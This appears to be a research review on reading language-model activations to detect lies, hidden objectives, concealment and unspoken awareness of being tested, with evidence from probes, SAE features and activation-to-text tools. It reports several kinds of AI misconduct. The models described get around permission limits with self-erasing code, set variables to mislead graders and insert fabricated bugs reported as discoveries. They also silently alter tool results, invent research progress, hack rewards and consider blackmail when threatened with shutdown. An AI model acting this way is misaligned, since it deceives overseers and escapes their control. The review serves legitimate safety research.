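Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE features directly with raw activations. They trained the same kinds of probe on vectors from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and on the activations those vectors produced in a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 features. The training data were 1,000 examples involving fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the four test sets contained other kinds of lie.

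The table gives AUCs for two versions of a simple linear probe. The "transfer" columns are for probes trained on the 1,000 examples. For the "same set" columns, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its reply, trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations from each test set, and tested it on the other half.

| What the model lies about | Raw, transfer | SAE, transfer | Raw, same set | SAE, same set |
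|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

SAE features gave no clear gain. The transfer results are not very informative, because both versions did no better than chance on three of the four sets. The "same set" results are more informative and suggest that the SAE kept most of the relevant information without making it easier to find. Moustafa and colleagues mention the two hazardous sets as a partial exception in favour of SAE features. But the SAE's AUC advantage on the multiple-choice questions never exceeds 0.01, and it did worse on the last set with every probe.

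On the last set, the linear probe's AUC in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B was 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, too far below 0.5 to be simply noise. The probe usually rated the honest response as more deceptive than the lie. The researchers suggest that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned something else that usually accompanied the training lies, such as a confident tone, which denials of knowledge lack. Reversing the score would give a good detector for this set, but discovering that requires labelled lies of the same kind.

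No kind of training lie was best for every test set, and the mixture of all three was never the best. Moving the linear probe from a fifth to two-thirds of the way through Mistral's layers raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the model's lies about itself, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on hazardous multiple-choice questions. A detector that works on one kind of lie therefore needs testing on each new kind before anyone relies on it.

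### Wider comparisons of SAE features with ordinary probes

The result on lies fits a pattern from other classification tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence implies another. They built the SAE probe by fitting a linear classifier to the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

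One study tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help a researcher. For each dataset, the researcher would choose the method that did best on validation data, and the study compared the chosen methods' scores on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Including it also gave no average benefit when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some of the training labels were wrong, the SAE probe did worse than a standard linear probe.

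SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language. This condition matters most for lie detection, since a researcher can't collect every kind of lie in advance. The follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers compared them with a stronger baseline.

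Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar weakness when they tried to detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreak prompts. Ordinary linear probes on Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from the training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

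The most useful test for finding the cause was to train a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream. This probe can use every feature, so its performance doesn't depend on selecting the right ones. It still did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original vectors, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduced the gap in artificial data, where the true features are known. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) Noisy labels in real datasets therefore don't fully explain the gap. However, the probes had the advantage of training on labels for each feature, which SAEs don't use.

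Linear probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce the same vector, so no linear rule can always determine whether a given concept is present. In its experiments, linear probes failed on combinations of familiar concepts that had never occurred together in training. The paper argues for improving sparse methods and suggests that the SAE's dictionary may be a bigger problem than its encoder.

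SAE features were more useful for finding flaws in the data. Smith and colleagues learned from them that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before comparing the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods, but a list of readable features is still a convenient way to check whether a set of lies differs from the honest examples in some irrelevant way.

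### Steering features linked to deception

A feature could be a mediocre detector of deception and still help cause it. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for such features in Qwen3-4B. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so these are not residual-stream SAE features.

In the prompts, the researchers gave the model a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden, and then a user asked for it. They traced connections between features from words like "private" and "hidden" through to the output, and kept the 112 features that could flip the model's behaviour when steered.

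They then steered the ten features that occurred most often. Suppressing all ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been hiding it. Amplifying them made it hide the word in only 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, and made it reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had been hiding it. Suppressing just two of the features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", also made the model reveal the word every time. Suppressing pairs of the other eight did so 45.8% of the time on average.

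These features clearly affect whether the model reveals the secret, but the study had already selected all 112 for their effect when steered. The comparison also favours frequently active features, because steering added or subtracted five times a feature's activation and so did nothing to a control feature that was inactive on the prompt. Suppressing an active feature changed its activation from x to −4x, far outside its range in ordinary text.

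The study also defined deception very broadly. It counted any response that didn't reveal the word, including an open refusal to share it, and would have counted nonsense too. The features may therefore represent confidentiality, which a model can maintain without lying.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) used SAE features to test more strategic lies in Llama 3.3 70B, in a game where the model lied about which faction it belonged to. The researchers searched for features with labels about deception, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned them fully up or down, but the model kept lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the features may have detected talk of deception without much affecting what the model wrote. Because the researchers chose the features by label, the result is only weak evidence about whether other features in the same SAE could have stopped the lies.

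### Known names, unknown names and wrong answers

Models also give false answers because they lack the right information, and researchers have learned more about this kind of error from SAE features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

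The researchers recorded how often each Gemma Scope feature was active at the last token of a name. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 as an "unknown" feature. To find features that weren't specific to one category, such as films, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the top one. The best features were in the middle layers. The "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

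These features came from SAEs for the base model, but they also affected the chat model, which has learned to decline some questions it can't answer. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Amplifying the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Random features served as controls. The edits were very large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. However, removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, which doesn't involve amplifying a feature, also greatly reduced refusals.

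Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some attention heads copy facts about a name from its last token to the position where the model answers. These heads attend less to unknown names, and amplifying the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to known names too.

A model can recognise a name without knowing every fact about it, so the researchers also looked for features that predict a wrong answer directly. In the chat model Gemma 2B, the best feature had an AUC of 0.732 just before the model began its answer, close to the 0.715 that Nourbakhsh and colleagues obtained on multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, this feature fires on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. A feature like this may help decide which answers to check, but it would miss many errors.

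Raw activations can do much better when the probe learns from labelled examples. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe's AUC was at least 0.367 higher than the best sampling method's, with a median gap of 0.453. The sampling methods were fairly easy to beat. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.453 means the sampling method scored at most 0.547, hardly better than chance. Sampling also misses any error that a model repeats consistently.

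### Signs of unfamiliar input

*At the Edge of Understanding* uses SAEs to detect input unlike anything in a model's training data, where errors are more likely. It doesn't depend on what any feature means. The idea is that an SAE will need more features to describe an unfamiliar vector, or rarer ones, or will reconstruct it badly. The "energy score" combines these signs:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ f(i) log((1 − p(i)) / p(i))

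Here s is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, f(i) is the activation of feature i, and p(i) is the fraction of training tokens on which that feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on half of all training tokens adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds 4.6 times its activation. Fixing the number of active features would hide part of this signal, so the researchers used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

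One test used a small GPT-2 model trained only on children's stories without typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active at layer 6 than on clean text. The model reads one character at a time, so the typos didn't change the number of tokens.

Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 66.7% to 51.0%. More features became active as typos increased, but this increase is harder to interpret because Llama's tokens are longer and a misspelled word often splits into several. The extra tokens could account for some of the extra features.

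The researchers also compared jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama with ones that failed. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of a failed one. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen the features for their correlation with success. As a stronger test, they fine-tuned the model so that its features on successful jailbreaks resembled those on failed ones. This reduced the success rate on 1,988 new prompts from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU.

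The same kind of training also raised Llama's accuracy from 49.5% to 58.3% on questions about passages with speech-recognition errors. But its accuracy on clean versions of the passages rose nearly as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement may have come from practice at the task rather than from correcting the model's response to unfamiliar text.

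## Unspoken content in reasoning and in deployed models

Developers who examine a new model before release don't know in advance what it may be concealing, unlike the researchers in the experiments on lies, who had arranged the concealment themselves. The developers find an odd transcript and try to work out from the activations why the model produced it. Most published examples come from Anthropic, which can read the activations of its own Claude models.

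An active feature may reflect a concept, a belief, an intention or a feeling, and each needs different evidence. An accurate label is enough to show that the model represents a concept. A belief is a representation that something is true, for example that a conversation is a test, and changing it should change the model's behaviour accordingly. An intention should appear before the action and help cause it. A feeling would be an experience, which none of the methods here can detect.

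### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes answer thrashing, in which the model alternated between two answers during training. In the published example, the task is to find the area of a triangle. The model reaches −½S = −12, multiplies both sides by −2 and gets the correct answer, 24, but keeps writing 48. Its text includes an apology, a complaint in capitals that it has typed 48 again, and a suggestion that a demon has possessed it. It finally derives 24 again but gives 48 as its answer.

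The cause was a faulty answer key, which had led training to reward 48 on this problem. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to an output, to trace the written "48" to a "say 48" feature. This feature was active in the problem statement, before the model had done any working. An activation oracle applied to a token in the same statement described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48". Activation oracles can produce false descriptions, but here the graph and the training record also point to a memorised answer.

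The activations helped explain where the wrong answer came from, but they did not expose a hidden answer, since both answers appear in the model's reasoning. Calling the final answer a lie would be odd, because the model had written several times that the area was 24.

A feature labeled as panic and anxiety was also active in cases of thrashing. A feature labeled as frustration was active in some of these cases, and one labeled as self-deprecating admissions of slips was active in many. The panic feature was also active in many other long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in a relevant context in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. That figure covers training in general, so it doesn't show how much more active the feature is during thrashing than during other hard problems.

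The model's own words make these features harder to interpret. Once the model has written "AAGGH", a panic feature may respond to that text just as it would to a frightened character in a novel. A useful check would be whether the feature becomes active before the first exclamation. The frustration feature has a similar problem. In one example, it was active when the model, stuck on an integral, arrived at I = I, wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then called the result amazing.

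In an interview before release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as a plausible source of bad experience, because something overrides the model's own calculation. A model could assemble this argument about the structure of the situation from human writing about minds, without feeling anything. Anthropic is uncertain whether concepts like welfare apply to Claude. It did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

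Anthropic also compared SAE features across stages of Opus 4.6's training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, and features for science-fiction AIs became less active on tests designed to elicit misbehavior. In the same comparison for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for being evaluated had become much more active. Such changes can help researchers decide what to investigate.

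### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses two episodes from Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model got around a limit on its permissions and used code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. The SAE features active in these episodes had labels such as "concealment", "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe an activation vector in sentences. Its descriptions of the first episode included "escalating excitement" while the model built the workaround and "cleanup to avoid detection" afterwards.

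Much of the evidence for an intention to conceal comes from the behaviour, since self-erasing code hides something regardless of which features are active. The features are weaker evidence than their labels suggest, because a model reading such code would also need the concept of concealment to understand it. One control would be to show the same model the finished transcript, presented as somebody else's work. If the features were just as active, they would probably represent what the code does. If they were active before the model had written anything revealing, that would be better evidence of a plan.

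### Functional emotions or situational contexts

Peiris points out that Anthropic used different tools on different kinds of misbehaviour. Its published analysis of the concealment episodes uses SAE features and the verbalizer. For failed tasks that ended in reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task), it uses emotion vectors. These are directions derived from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions.

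The results for emotion vectors are hard to reconcile. On failed tasks, the "desperation" signal rose while the model was stuck and fell once it found a shortcut, which could mean that negative emotion leads to cheating. But steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative emotions made them rarer.

Peiris offers two interpretations. The first is that the model has functional emotions, meaning internal states that function as emotions and drive behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. The second is that the model represents its situation, including how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors would then capture part of this representation only because people describe such situations in emotional language.

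Peiris favours the situational reading for several reasons. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, but both vectors made the model more careful. In earlier work on Sonnet 4.5, steering towards desperation increased reward hacking without making the text sound desperate. Steering away from calm also increased reward hacking, but it filled the text with capitals and interruptions. When Mythos Preview faced an impossible proof, the signals for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris interprets as a change of situation from stuck to finished.

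These observations don't seem decisive. People can cheat out of desperation while sounding calm, and are often satisfied with wrong proofs. The situational reading is also very flexible, since one can usually name a suitable situation after seeing the result.

Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes. If they stay flat while the SAE features for concealment are strongly active, a monitor that watches for emotions would miss this kind of behaviour. That result would be useful, though it wouldn't show what desperation does on failed tasks. If the emotion vectors rise and fall with the concealment features, Peiris would count that in favour of functional emotions. This outcome would be less conclusive, because emotion vectors would also correlate with some situations under the situational reading.

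A second test would be to run the SAE on the failed tasks. If features for reward hacking activate before the desperation signal rises, desperation probably didn't cause the hack.

Peiris also suggests a comparison that needs only the directions. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" has a cosine of about 0.13 with the ten emotion vectors nearest to it. Since 0.13² is 0.017, any one of those vectors accounts for under 2% of the feature's squared length. The same calculation for the concealment features would show whether they lie in a similar region. It would be better to measure how much of each feature lies in the space spanned by all 171 emotion vectors, because many small overlaps can add up.

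### What the J-lens showed in audits

The J-lens gives words instead of feature labels, so it avoids the labelling errors described earlier, though a word can still be ambiguous. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. Just before the model replied, the top words included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

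Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs. The words therefore don't show an intention to blackmail, only that the model represented blackmail as a possibility, as any attentive reader of the emails would.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To test whether these words affected behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens connected with artificial situations, including "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark", and removed their J-lens directions from the middle layers at every position. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0.

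This is fairly good evidence for something like a belief. The model usually stated that the scenario was artificial, and removing the representation changed its behaviour as one would expect if it now took the threat as real. It still refused in most of the edited runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. However, the main comparison is with an unedited model. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how much blackmail a large edit causes by itself. The list includes "sham" and the fragment "fals", so the edit may have weakened suspicion in general.

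A related edit had a different effect on Opus 4.6. Anthropic subtracted a direction representing the idea of being tested, obtained from pairs of prompts, at about the greatest strength that left the model's text normal. The model mentioned tests less, but its rates stayed near zero on the blackmail evaluation and two similar ones. In broader automated audits, one of the four directions Anthropic tried moderately increased cooperation with misuse, and by more than random directions did. Anthropic adds that the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do so with real users too.

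The timing of a word can help distinguish a concept from an intention. In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, then decided to insert a fabricated one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the text contained any word about deception. In another case, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, when there was no error to hide yet. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

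A model can also hold a correct belief and still reply dishonestly. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model didn't tell the user that the results were fake. Instead, it ignored them and reported research progress it had made up. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the top words changed to "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

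The researchers picked these transcripts because the model had behaved oddly in them, so the transcripts can't show how often "fake" or "panic" appears when nothing is wrong. Two models with known faults allowed a fairer comparison. In one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent at the start of its replies to 40 ordinary coding prompts, and almost absent in a version without this fault. But these words already appeared when the model had only read documents about such cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. At that stage they can hardly show an intention to cheat in a way it had practised.

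The other model had learned to cater to the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers in training, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared at the start of its replies even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model, and the plain logit lens showed neither word. A signal that is present even on arithmetic can reveal a hidden objective, but not which answers the objective affected.

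Some of the unspoken words look like reactions. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had ranked lower, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, though the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. The researchers are cautious about reading this as annoyance at failing, since the word might depend on the instruction and not on the failure.

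### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences, which can state the relations between concepts that a list of words leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a short description z. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

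loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The design resembles an SAE with text in place of feature activations. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, except that the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied h. The copies can't do these tasks without training, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to turn vectors into these summaries and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the vector, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style.

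The summaries alone explained a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Good SAEs often reach 0.9, though on other models and layers. On tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative with more training, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

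The loss doesn't reward true descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction, which suggests that the two models hadn't developed a private code. False statements are a bigger problem. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

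These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify. Claims that the model "suspects" or "plans" something are harder to check, and Opus 4.5 may have chosen these words partly by guessing what a model would be thinking.

Editing a description gives a more direct test. Opus 4.6 had read a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the model read in its system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random edit did. This suggests that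 the model represented and used information about the reward, although its behaviour on this prompt was brittle and didn't recur through the public interface.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and confirmed this independently by finding examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

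In a case like the silent replacement above, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

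The descriptions of a Mythos Preview transcript come closer to describing an intention. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader. The code shows that the variable was false, but the evidence for its purpose comes only from the descriptions, and no test changed the underlying representation to see what effect that would have.

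### Unverbalized evaluation awareness

If a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. To look for unspoken recognition in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if a grader model found a sign of awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with the researchers' judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

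This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, there was no mention of a test in any transcript. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise level. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 14%, so rates just above 5% on the evaluations aren't clearly higher than noise.

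The grader also used a broad definition of awareness. It accepted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a well-known science benchmark, but recognising the style of a question doesn't require believing that a test is under way. A description from the blackmail test, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", is much closer to expressing that belief.

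The researchers tested whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic left it equal or lower on all eleven evaluations tested, though several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards a direction for being tested raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. The steering result is weaker evidence if the descriptions came from the steered activations, because adding a vector for testing should itself make a verbalizer mention testing. The researchers claim only that the measure can compare conditions, not that a score of 20% means the model has a 20% belief that it is being tested.

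The blackmail test shows why the absolute numbers need care. In that test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own text did, and even tokens next to an explicit statement about a test had descriptions with no sign of awareness. Anthropic had used an activation oracle on the same model and test, again with 50 random tokens, and found very high rates of awareness, often in transcripts that never mentioned a test. At least one of the two methods must give the wrong rate. The question put to an oracle may suggest an answer. Treating one token as enough also increases false alarms, as using maximum scores does.

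### Sentences and SAE features as evidence

Sentences can express a claim, which makes them better suited than feature labels to describing a belief. They are also easier to get wrong:

| | SAE features | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Strengths of features from a fixed dictionary | A few short passages of text |
| Relations between concepts | Usually missing, unless a feature represents them | Stated, but sometimes invented |
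| Main errors | Wrong labels and missing features | False details, and inferences that go beyond the activation |
| Tracing a reading to its source | Each feature has a known direction | No way to tell which part of the vector led to a claim |
| Cost per activation | One pass through a small network | About 500 generated tokens |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two methods on the same activations and found that they mostly agreed, although the written descriptions were often more specific than any feature. A feature can therefore support the theme of a description without supporting its details.

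The researchers also compared the tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective like the one described above. An AI agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data. SAE features didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

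That comparison somewhat favours the sentences. The SAE was trained only on generic text, in which the connecting idea rarely appears, whereas the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and so already had the knowledge in its weights. The verbalizer might have recognised the chocolate in an activation and supplied the explanation from that knowledge. This matters little for an auditor who wants a lead, but a great deal for the claim that the model was representing its objective at that moment. The layer also mattered, since a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

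### Anthropic's monitors in December 2026

Reading activations becomes more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also investigates real incidents, including cases where models tried to cover up forbidden actions, and often has to work out what the model represented when it acted.

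Translating activations into sentences takes so much compute that an auditor has to choose which activations to translate. At 500 generated tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token response would take 5 million tokens. Anthropic nevertheless runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
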